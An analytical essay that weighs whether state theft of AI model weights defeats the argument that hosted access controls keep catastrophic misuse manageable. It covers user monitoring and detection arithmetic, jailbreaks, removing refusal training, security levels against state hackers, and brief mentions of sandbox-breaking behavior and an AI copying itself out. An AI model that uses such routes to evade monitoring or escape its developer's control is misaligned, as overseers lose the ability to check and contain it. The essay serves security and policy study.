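# Does theft of AI model weights by states defeat the case for access controls?

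## The access-control argument and what weight theft does to it

An AI developer that hosts its own model can decide who uses it and for what. Some people conclude from this that catastrophic misuse of AI, such as help with a biological weapon or very large cyberattacks, is manageable, and more so than misalignment, in which an AI system itself pursues harmful ends. That conclusion depends on nobody else getting a copy of the model. States with strong intelligence services may be able to steal one, and people disagree about how much of the argument still holds if they can.

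### Weights, hosting and a restricted release

Training adjusts a language model's numerical parameters, and their final values are the model's weights. A thief would copy these as a very large file of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of the subject, by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because most of the cost of a model goes into producing them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. Anyone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its parts. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

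Under hosted access, the customer never holds the weights. The customer sends a request through a chat application or a programming interface (an API), the model runs on machines the developer owns or rents, and the customer receives only the answer. Every request therefore passes a point where the developer can inspect and refuse it. Access controls are all the measures the developer takes at or before that point: identity checks, regional bans, restricted releases, monitoring, filters and account bans.

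Anthropic uses several of these for its most capable models. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anyone can use Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, block exploit generation, penetration testing and most biology research, and that an earlier Anthropic model answers instead. Mythos has no such blocks, so Anthropic offers it to vetted organisations through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Anthropic also keeps these organisations' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according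 to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The restriction began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a preview of the first Mythos to selected organisations instead of releasing it. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reason, which was that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities.

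If the two products really differ only in their safeguards, then only the software and paperwork around the weights separate the public model from the restricted one, and someone who copied the weights behind Fable would also have Mythos.

### The tractability claim

The tractability claim holds that access controls make catastrophic misuse manageable in a way that misalignment is not. Its reasoning about misuse has three premises and a conclusion:

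1. An actor can reach the dangerous capability only through the developer.
2. The developer can tell dangerous users from the others.
3. The developer can refuse the dangerous users, or stop them before they have had enough help to cause a catastrophe.
4. So few dangerous actors get the capability.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024) works out premises 2 and 3 in the most detail. Ryan Greenblatt wrote the post with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, and it appears on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Users can jailbreak current models, which means crafting inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a decade of research has made only slow progress against such attacks. Greenblatt therefore proposes monitoring users instead of relying on the model to refuse.

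For biology, he would remove the dangerous material from the main model's training data. Customers who need that material could use a separate, more expensive model after submitting a passport or similar proof of identity. Several AI monitors would score each query and answer, and human experts would audit the most suspicious ones. Users they caught would face a permanent ban and referral to the FBI.

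The monitors need not be good, because Greenblatt assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs hundreds of queries. In the worked example in the Redwood Research text, auditors can afford to read one query in a thousand, the system catches any given dangerous query with a probability of only 5%, and the attack takes 100 queries. The chance of catching the user at least once is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

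The calculation assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. This favours the defender, because a phrasing that evades the monitors once may well evade them again. Greenblatt hopes that attackers will be banned before they can practise enough to find such a phrasing. He also accounts for the number of attackers. With 200 of them, a failure rate of 0.6% would let about one through, so he proposes that a developer with more than three open FBI investigations either close the service or make the monitoring much more reliable. Controls on cybercrime can be looser, because skilled criminals already exist and the model mostly makes their labour cheaper. Keeping damage under $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries under about 100,000.

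Buck Shlegeris makes the same point in *Buck's Shortform*, writing that a developer can address one kind of misuse by "preventing users of your AIs from doing catastrophically bad things". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* went further, summing up the solution as "keep the model behind an API. Probably not that complicated."

Greenblatt calls the measures non-trivial, doubts that developers will adopt them by default, and concludes only that they might work. He says that most people would do more good by working on misalignment than on misuse over an API, and he expects the solutions to the two problems to be mostly separate. The claim that API misuse is tractable and misalignment is not therefore goes further than the best argument published for it.

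Greenblatt does not argue for premise 1. When a commenter objected that open models were the hard part of the problem, he replied that the post concerned a lab serving customers and assumed that the lab had contained its AI ("made it hard to steal, let alone open sourcing it"). He was therefore aware of theft and made its absence a condition of his argument. Whether that condition holds is a question about computer security and espionage, and the rest of his argument does not help answer it.

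### What theft does to the premises

If a state copies the weights and runs them in its own data centre, premise 2 can remain true, since the developer may be excellent at picking out dangerous customers, and so can premise 3. But neither applies to the thief, who has no account to close and sends the developer no queries to audit. In Greenblatt's formula, the exponent is the number of dangerous queries the monitors check. For a thief that number is zero, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95⁰ = 0. It would still be zero if the monitors caught half of all dangerous queries instead of one in twenty.

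Weight theft is a possible defeater of the access-control argument, meaning a consideration that, if true, removes the argument's support for its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true. Few dangerous actors might hold the capability if the thief guards its copy closely or had the capability already, but the developer's controls would no longer be the reason.

Three other ways around the controls resemble weight theft but work differently. A jailbreak defeats premise 3, and sometimes premise 2, but not premise 1. The jailbreaker is still a customer, and the developer still has a record of his requests. The developer can ban him and repair the filter the next day, whereas repairing the filter has no effect on a stolen copy.

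Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies some of the capability but none of the weights. It also goes through the developer's API, so account monitoring might catch it. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. Distillation and weight theft need separate names here because a developer could close every route to the weights and still lose capability through its own API.

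In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights, which makes premise 1 false for everyone at once. As RAND notes, securing particular copies then has no value. Redwood Research warns near the top of Greenblatt's post that his measures do not help with open models at all. Theft is different because the developer still believes premise 1 and may keep planning around it, and because only the thief has the stolen copy at first.

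### Whom the controls keep out

Whether theft by a state defeats the argument depends on whether the conclusion counted states among the "dangerous actors". Greenblatt's bioterrorism case concerns a small team who are not top experts and would get stuck without help. Companies often have the same people in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Buck treats government leaders or company heads using AI to gain far more power over everyone else as a separate threat that needs different solutions.

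On that narrow reading, the argument does not cover a state with stolen weights, and the theft matters only if the copy reaches the kinds of people the controls targeted. One commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* supported the narrow reading for models no better than human experts, because a state can hire the experts instead. Once a model is better than they are, the commenter said, attacking it becomes worth the effort for a state.

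Companies' practices fit the narrow reading badly. Regional bans shut out whole countries, including China and Russia, so they cover ministries and military laboratories as well as students. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned from unsupported countries such as China, partly because, it said, governments can compel such companies to cooperate with their intelligence services. Government controls also fit the narrow reading badly. According to notices on Anthropic's Mythos page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations with the US government's approval, under a heading about the end of export controls. Export controls exist to keep things from foreign recipients, including states. Bengio and colleagues report, from AI companies' security analyses, that groups associated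 with states already use AI tools in their cyber operations, so some of the users whom monitoring and account bans should stop are working for governments.

Someone defending Greenblatt's argument about bioterrorists can therefore reply that states were never the target. A company that bans users by country cannot.

### Grading the thieves and the defences

States run both cheap and expensive operations, so asking whether a state can steal the weights is too coarse. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each can stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research secrets, reprints the OC definitions, which give rough upper limits on people, time and money.

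| | The operation (OC) | The protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur: one person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can likely thwart most such professional efforts |
| 3 | Crime syndicate: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Can likely thwart syndicates and insiders |
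| 4 | Standard operation of a leading cyber institution: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Can likely thwart most such standard operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operation of the most capable states: 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

For SL1 to SL4, RAND describes a system that can "likely" thwart the attack, but for SL5, in the last row, it asks only that someone could plausibly make that claim. The OC classes describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. A state therefore has to decide how high a priority a model's weights are, and a developer at SL4 would be safe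 from most of that state's operations but exposed to its few largest.

Most of the people in this dispute could accept everything up to this point. They disagree about the following:

- What would a developer have to do to withstand an OC5 operation, and could it still serve customers while doing it?
- How far are the companies from that level today?
- Have states tried to take weights, and would a developer notice if one had succeeded?
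- What could a state do with a stolen model that it could not do with its own scientists, its own hackers and its own models?
- Would the copy stay with the state that took it, or reach the criminals and terrorists whom the controls were meant to keep out?
- If anyone can download a comparable open-weight model some months later, how much harm does the theft add in the meantime?
- If premise 1 does fail, is misuse still the easier problem, or does it become as hard as misalignment?

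## The case that theft by states defeats the argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive by 2027. Lawfare defines AGI as AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people, and notes that Aschenbrenner was also raising an investment fund based on his thesis. In the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he bluntly states the case against relying on access controls. He writes that all protective measures are "for naught" if a terrorist or rogue state can steal the model and get around "any safety layers".

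AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines China stealing an AI model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, argues from what real companies have promised. He concludes in his 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that no company is on track to protect its most important future models from states.

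None of them sets out the whole argument in order, but their claims fit together like this:

1. The more dangerous a model is, the more a capable state wants it.
2. The most capable states can beat a commercial company's security.
3. A stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring, bans or filters.
4. Nobody can take the copy back.
5. A state needs to succeed only once, against one developer.

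If all of this is right, access controls fail first on the most dangerous models, which are the ones that most need them.

### How well the steps hold

Aschenbrenner expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency, backed by billions of dollars and thousands of employees. He did not think this had happened by 2024, writing that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China and that China's leaders probably did not yet take AGI seriously. Priority matters because even strong states ration their best operations. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said in a 2024 talk that advanced state attackers can compromise almost any target, but that each attack takes enough resources that they have to choose among them.

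A model's danger is different from its value to a state. In AI 2027, Agent-1 could already give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons, but Chinese leaders consider stealing it to speed up their AI research by nearly 50%. They believe they may get only one chance, and end up taking the more capable Agent-2. If states behave like this, a model could be dangerous in a terrorist's hands for some time before any state uses its best operation to steal it, and access controls would work until then. But a general-purpose model has all its abilities in one set of weights, so a state that steals it for research also gets its dangerous biological capabilities.

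Aschenbrenner supports the claim that states can beat commercial security by listing past operations. States or less advanced attackers have taken over phones remotely, infiltrated a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and copied 22 million US security clearance files. The list includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often such operations fail. He also cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China would probably still get the weights if stealing them were its first priority. The expert thought it would take something close to a government project to reduce that probability to single digits.

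One anonymous estimate is thin support, but others who have studied the problem mostly agree that companies acting alone may be unable to stop states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping motivated states may be impossible without government help. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), by a co-author of AI 2027, reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. There was a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and a consensus that the highest security level would probably require government assistance. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than their colleagues do, and the theft question covered any frontier model, including ones that might not be able to cause a catastrophe.

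There is much less agreement about what a well-protected developer could achieve. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes RAND on the experts it surveyed. Some thought that measures meant to stop criminal syndicates would be enough against everyone, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The second step is therefore fairly well supported when the strongest few states target today's kind of company, but unsettled beyond that. Even in AI 2027, where China steals a model, Russia tries to steal the same one and fails.

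The third step is the hardest to dispute. Monitoring and bans run on the developer's machines, so they don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is copied with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training. Ladish reports that his group did this to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars.

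One of Greenblatt's measures, keeping dangerous biological material out of the training data, would still affect a stolen copy. This might slow a thief but might not slow a state much, since a state can employ biologists and train the model further. In AI 2027, an outside evaluator gives a later model, Agent-3-mini, extra training on publicly available biological weapons data and finds it frighteningly good at instructing amateurs. That result is imagined, but it illustrates why removing data is a weak answer to theft.

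Nobody can recall a copied file either. In AI 2027, the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do no serious immediate damage. The copy does become outdated, though. By August 2027 in the scenario, China's systems multiply the pace of its AI research by 10, while the American ones multiply theirs by 25. An outdated model is less useful in a race for the best one, but it can be just as dangerous. If it could help an amateur make a pathogen in February, it can still do so in December, unless vaccines or other defences have improved.

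The last step is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose five developers had equally dangerous models, and a state had a 20% chance of stealing from each. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If a government project cut the chance of theft to 5% for each developer, the state would still have about a 23% chance of stealing weights from at least one of them. These numbers are only illustrative. Repeated attempts help the attacker here, whereas they helped the monitors in Greenblatt's case, and a state can target whichever developer has the worst security.

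The formula treats the attempts as independent, but they probably would not be. A flaw in hardware that several developers share could expose all of them, while a detected theft would make the next one harder. Dean expects the American government to learn of the theft of Agent-2 within a month and to help OpenBrain improve its security. In the scenario, China does not steal another model's weights after that. One theft is enough to give one state one model, but the five steps do not show whether anyone else would get that model or whether the state could get the next one.

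AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still a guess about what would happen. China also steals Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another AI Futures Project scenario, but this is better read as the same forecast repeated than as a second piece of evidence.

### Losing a lead and suffering a catastrophe

These writers mainly fear that the United States would lose its lead through theft. Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models begin to improve each other very quickly. China could then start the same process, and the American lead would vanish. Much of his chapter concerns the theft of research ideas, which he thinks would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China. War on the Rocks (2025), a defence-policy publication,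 similarly warned that every day without serious security leaves AI research open to theft. It disputed the view that companies' own incentives, together with export controls, will keep the best systems from Beijing.

Catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist attack with a stolen model, is a different harm from a lost lead, because the United States could not prevent it just by staying far ahead. Aschenbrenner makes the same distinction in a footnote about nuclear weapons, where he writes that countries work hard to keep them from rogue states even when their own arsenals would remain far superior, because a few weapons in reckless hands can do great damage.

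The smaller part of his chapter therefore bears on the tractability claim. He argues that a thief escapes every safety layer, and he warns that new weapons of mass destruction invented with AI would spread to dozens of rogue states. He also names Russia, Iran and North Korea as capable hackers whom people forget while thinking about China. These points apply regardless of who is ahead. His arguments about research ideas and the length of the American lead do depend on who is ahead, and someone could accept all of them and still fully hold the tractability claim. They would be good reasons to spend more on security, but they do not show that access controls fail to prevent misuse.

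The same goes for much of Stein-Perlman's post. His main reason for wanting protection against states concerns racing, because a developer whose research-accelerating AI can immediately be stolen cannot give safety much priority without risking being overtaken. In AI 2027, too, China uses the stolen Agent-2 for AI research, and the theft does not lead to an attack with a biological weapon.

A state's own use of the model is harder to classify. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people who want to work on the problem, lists four outcomes to avoid. In one, terrorists use an unguarded model to make a bioweapon, which is clearly misuse. In another, a state uses a stolen model for surveillance and military power until its totalitarian rule becomes permanent. This bears on the tractability claim only if that claim covers states. The other two are failures of alignment or control,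 in which a state loses control of a system it built with the stolen model or an AI copies itself out.

### Full and partial defeat

Theft could defeat the argument fully or partially. The defeat is full if everyone the access controls would have kept out gets the capability anyway, because the controls then achieve nothing against catastrophic misuse. It is partial if the controls fail only against some actors or only after some date, as when only a few states can steal the weights and they don't share them. In that case the tractability claim holds for terrorists but not for states, so it is false if it was meant to cover both.

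Mark Zuckerberg came close to arguing that theft by states completely defeats the case for access controls in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 as an open-weight model. According to South China Morning Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI*, he wrote that closing models to keep them from China "will not work", because America's adversaries are "great at espionage" and could easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. Time reports that he thought most technology companies were far from having the security to prevent such theft. He used the risk of theft to argue for publishing weights.

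But even if Zuckerberg is right about espionage, his argument defeats the case for access controls only in part. He predicted that if all leading models were closed, a small number of large companies and America's adversaries would have them, and complained that everyone else would go without. That would presumably include a small group of terrorists, so closing a model would still keep it from the people Greenblatt's controls target, while publishing it would make it available to them. Zuckerberg had other reasons for openness, which may be better. In August 2026, when Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quoted him on making American open models the best in the world, which is an argument about competition and does not depend on theft.

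Aschenbrenner also writes as if theft would fully defeat the argument, and on his assumptions it would. He thought that AI companies in 2024 could barely defend themselves against amateurs, and that on their current course they would hand AGI to terrorist groups and dictators. If terrorists can steal a model directly, it makes no difference whether a state would share its copy. But if companies improve enough to stop everyone except China, theft defeats the argument only partially. He warns against fatalism even about China, saying that security only has to stay ahead of its efforts as they grow. Ladish is more hopeful, and calls securing weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because most of the necessary expertise already exists. For both of them, theft defeats the argument only if companies and governments fail to act.

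AI 2027 describes a partial defeat, in which a state steals one model but the controls on a newer and more dangerous one still work against terrorists. In July 2027, five months after the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public. The American government believes that terrorists who had its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the model is very hard to jailbreak, so terrorists can get little out of it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers.

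Stein-Perlman sees theft by states as mainly a problem for future models. He notes that companies said their 2025 models might help extremists, but not states, make bioweapons. For those models, he thought it appropriate to have security against criminal groups, which might steal and publish the weights, although being sure of safety would also require security against top states. He considers misuse through an API and theft by hackers much easier to prevent than misalignment and theft by states. He therefore agrees with half of the tractability claim, that misuse by customers is the easier problem. But preventing all misuse also requires secure weights, which he ranks among the hardest problems for future models.

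*Implications of the AI Security Gap* gives the clearest argument that theft by states only partly defeats the case for access controls. States with the strongest hackers do not want terrorists to have AGI either, so they would have reason to guard what they stole, though they might share it with allies. If it matters how many parties have the model, and which ones, then security that stops everyone except those states is worth having. But the post predicts that, if AGI comes soon, several Chinese and Western groups would reach it within about a year of each other, partly through theft. Unless the American government intervened, some of them would have poor security, and the technology would spread until it probably ended in catastrophe. By then the controls would have failed completely, but only partly because of theft by states, since some of those groups would have built their models themselves.

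## Three cases that the argument survives

Someone can accept that China could copy a frontier model this year and still believe that catastrophic misuse is manageable. They might think that the states able to steal a model are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with it, or that developers could stop even those states if somebody paid for the necessary security. Or they might expect dangerous capabilities to spread with or without theft, but think that society can prepare for their misuse. These views rest on different premises and partly contradict each other.

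### Who gains and who can steal

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out which capabilities require which level of security. Version 3.1, from April, is the latest on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means ability beyond what those actors would have without generative AI.

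For such a model, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The company admits that a theft "could be highly damaging", because defences against some CBRN weapons are hard to build. But it argues that the actors who would probably gain the most, those with low to medium resources, "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates. Earlier versions of the company's framework recommended only SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance group GovAI.

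This reasoning covers less than it seems to. The threshold counts only the uplift to low- and medium-resourced actors, so a model that greatly helped a state's weapons programme would not reach it for that reason. It may well be true that states gain less, since they can already employ experts, but Google DeepMind builds this into the definition and does not argue for it. The company also gives quite different reasons for its other thresholds:

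| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help low- to medium-resourced actors with CBRN weapons | SL2+ | The actors who gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
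| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 | A thief could progress to stronger models, though much of the acceleration would come from the systems around the model |
| Fully automate the work of AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

CBRN weapons are the only case where the company relies on the difference between those who would gain from a model and those who could steal it. For cyberattacks, it accepts that states may be interested and relies on society's ability to adapt. The highest security level it recommends is SL4, so a developer could follow every recommendation and still lose its most capable model to a state's top-priority operation.

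*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives another reason to worry less about states: other states can deter them. Hendrycks focuses mostly on rivals that might build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his commentary on the paper, he describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project by covertly degrading its training runs or physically attacking its data centres. Because each state knows this, all should be deterred from trying.

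Terrorists are different because nobody can reliably deter them, so the three authors want states to deny them the technology. Governments would track advanced AI chips roughly as they track fissile material, developers would protect their weights from rogue actors, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use. The last measure rests on essentially the access-control argument, now limited to rogue actors. Hendrycks accepts that this leaves weights exposed to the strongest states. He calls SL5 "a remarkably daunting task" and "arguably much less crucial" than the SL3 or SL4 security that would stop insiders and non-state groups.

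Readers of Hendrycks's commentary doubted that the threat of sabotage would work. One wrote that a state that launches nuclear weapons can be sure of retaliation, but a state racing to build superintelligence might hope that its security had become too good for sabotage to succeed, or that it no longer needed all its data centres. Another argued that cyberattacks disable their targets for days or weeks at most. A third pointed out that outsiders could hardly tell whether a hidden project was still catching up with ChatGPT or already making dangerous progress.

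I think these are serious objections to the plan for preventing a race, but they matter less for catastrophic misuse. A state that considers releasing a pathogen has to fear ordinary retaliation, including by military force. That threat doesn't depend on anyone disabling the state's data centres, though the victim does have to identify the attacker.

Both versions of this defence work only if every actor either cannot steal the weights or will not use them to cause a catastrophe. A small state with good hackers and little to lose might meet neither condition. Hendrycks includes rogue states among the actors that should be denied large amounts of computing power, and Aschenbrenner lists North Korea among the capable hackers.

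The defence would also fail if stolen weights spread from the state that took them to people who could not have stolen them directly. Suppose that a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing a model itself. Suppose also that a state has a 1 in 2 chance of stealing it, and that the state's copy then has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the group. The chance that the group gets the model through the state is

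0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025,

which is 25 times its chance of stealing the model directly. The numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough for terrorists to be bad at hacking. The state's copy has to stay where it is, and neither Google DeepMind's reasoning about CBRN weapons nor the threat of retaliation ensures that it will.

### Theft as an unpaid bill

A successful theft of weights might show only that the developer spent too little on security, not that adequate security is impossible. People who hold this view can accept that companies are badly protected today and still say that the access-control argument is sound in principle.

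The SL5 Task Force is the most organised attempt to act on it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with about 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials. They aim to write a technical standard and roadmap for protection against the most capable states. They start from RAND's list of 38 ways to attack model weights and compare the best existing security with what SL5 would require. Working groups then deal with machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, and build prototypes where current technology falls short.

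Engineers can name the routes a thief might take and work on closing them. If the most optimistic experts RAND surveyed are right, doing so would be fairly inexpensive.

The Institute for Security and Technology says that reaching SL5 while companies stay productive would take unprecedented coordination between AI companies, cloud providers and governments. It also thinks AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5 on the current path. The Task Force therefore wants to give American companies the option of reaching SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so.

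An option is useful only if the company uses it early enough. A company that waits until testers find a model dangerous could leave the weights exposed for up to half a year, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The company would therefore have to begin the switch before it finished training the model, and so before it knew for certain that the expense was necessary.

Security against states also has drawbacks besides its financial cost. Hendrycks warns that the time and expense of securing information against a superpower would seriously hurt American competitiveness. He notes that many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance, so a company might have to exclude some of its best staff. A developer that takes these measures while its competitors do not may lose business to them. Its efforts may also do little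 for everyone else, because a state can steal from a competitor instead. Google DeepMind likewise believes its own recommendations will be of limited use to society unless the whole industry follows them.

The defence therefore requires a design that works, and every developer with a comparably dangerous model would have to adopt it before training that model, probably because governments helped or forced them to. Either of two findings would defeat the defence. One is that even a developer that had done everything on the Task Force's list would probably lose its weights to a top-priority state operation, as the most pessimistic of RAND's experts believed. The other is that a developer could not isolate its weights enough to protect them and still serve customers.

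If neither is true, this defence comes closest to saving the original argument. It keeps access controls as the reason that misuse is manageable and is meant to make premise 1 true again. But it only supports the claim that developers could manage misuse this way. Anyone who says that access controls already do so is relying on security that won't exist until somebody pays for it.

### Resilience without control of the model

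Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think controlling who has powerful AI is a poor way to prevent catastrophes in the first place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that the main defences against misuse should be where attackers do harm. They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

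One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. A company's marketing department and a criminal may both ask for a persuasive email. The criminal's email is dangerous because of how he uses it, which the model has no information about. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack without anyone knowing whether a model wrote the message, or which one. For biological weapons, they would similarly restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment and screen purchases.

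The email example is a stronger objection to models that decide for themselves what to refuse than to Greenblatt's monitoring, which looks at a customer's identity and a long series of requests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that surveillance of users may be easier with proprietary models. Their more important objection is that nonproliferation will not last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the high cost of training one is insignificant for a state. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months, and that the public can soon use comparable models too. If so, a theft gives a state these capabilities some months earlier than it would otherwise have had them.

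*AI as Normal Technology* takes theft seriously as a possible shock, listing it alongside the release of an open-weight model as a way capabilities might spread suddenly. It treats this risk as a reason not to depend on nonproliferation, because a society that had relied on keeping weights secret would have neglected its other defences by the time the weights got out. Aschenbrenner also starts from the risk of theft, but concludes that developers must lock down their labs.

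The best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could get these tools freely, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems, so the tools made software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the older tools mainly found flaws, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos because models had also become very good at exploiting flaws.

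Biology is a harder case. Screening the suppliers of synthetic DNA could stop an amateur with a stolen model, but it would do little against a state that can make what it needs in its own laboratories. *AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI, so it also doesn't cover a state's own military use of a stolen model. Narayanan and Kapoor claim more than they need to when they say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. A model that can correct a novice's mistakes might help him far more than a web page would, even if the same screening would stop him in both cases.

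People can support resilience and still take the danger seriously. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner broadly accepts the reasons for fearing that widely available models could help someone kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the risk, because she thinks it would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She considers resilience a better option, though not a perfect one.

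This reply keeps the conclusion that misuse is manageable but gives up the argument for it, which relied on access controls. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences elsewhere could make misuse manageable, and that relying on control of the model may leave people less safe. Someone who moves from Greenblatt's position to theirs after learning that states can steal weights has conceded that theft defeats the argument from access controls, and has found a new reason for the same conclusion.

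Such a person also can't contrast misuse with misalignment as sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defences they recommend against misuse, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, would also help against misaligned AI. On their view misuse may be manageable, but if so, misalignment is manageable in the same way.

Resilience depends on defenders preparing fast enough for each dangerous capability as it spreads. It would fail if a capability made attacks much easier and no affordable defence existed. It might also fail for ordinary political reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little to build resilience so far and is bad at the patient work of legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires.

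### Where the defences conflict

The SL5 Task Force thinks that preventing theft by states is worth an enormous industry-wide effort. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adversaries will match the capability within months anyway, that effort would delay them only by those months, and hospitals or power companies might make better use of the money. The two sides can agree that theft is bad and still give opposite advice on how to spend the next billion dollars. Which advice is better depends largely on how long a closed model stays ahead of the models that anyone can download.

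SL5 also conflicts with deterrence in a less obvious way. Hendrycks wants states to be able to detect and disable one another's dangerous projects, and so recommends transparency into data centres. But a data centre secure enough to keep out the best foreign spies would also be harder for rival states to monitor or sabotage. If a developer reached SL5, its government might become more confident that nobody could stop the project, and its rivals would have more reason to attack early or to use missiles instead of hackers. Governments might solve part of this problem by agreeing to inspections, because a state could admit inspectors and still keep thieves out.

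Hendrycks also believes that governments can control advanced AI chips much as they control fissile material, but Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. Hendrycks has a point about training a frontier model, which takes a very large number of chips that are hard to hide. But someone who steals the weights skips the training, so chip controls that would stop a terrorist group from building its own frontier model might not stop it from using a stolen one.

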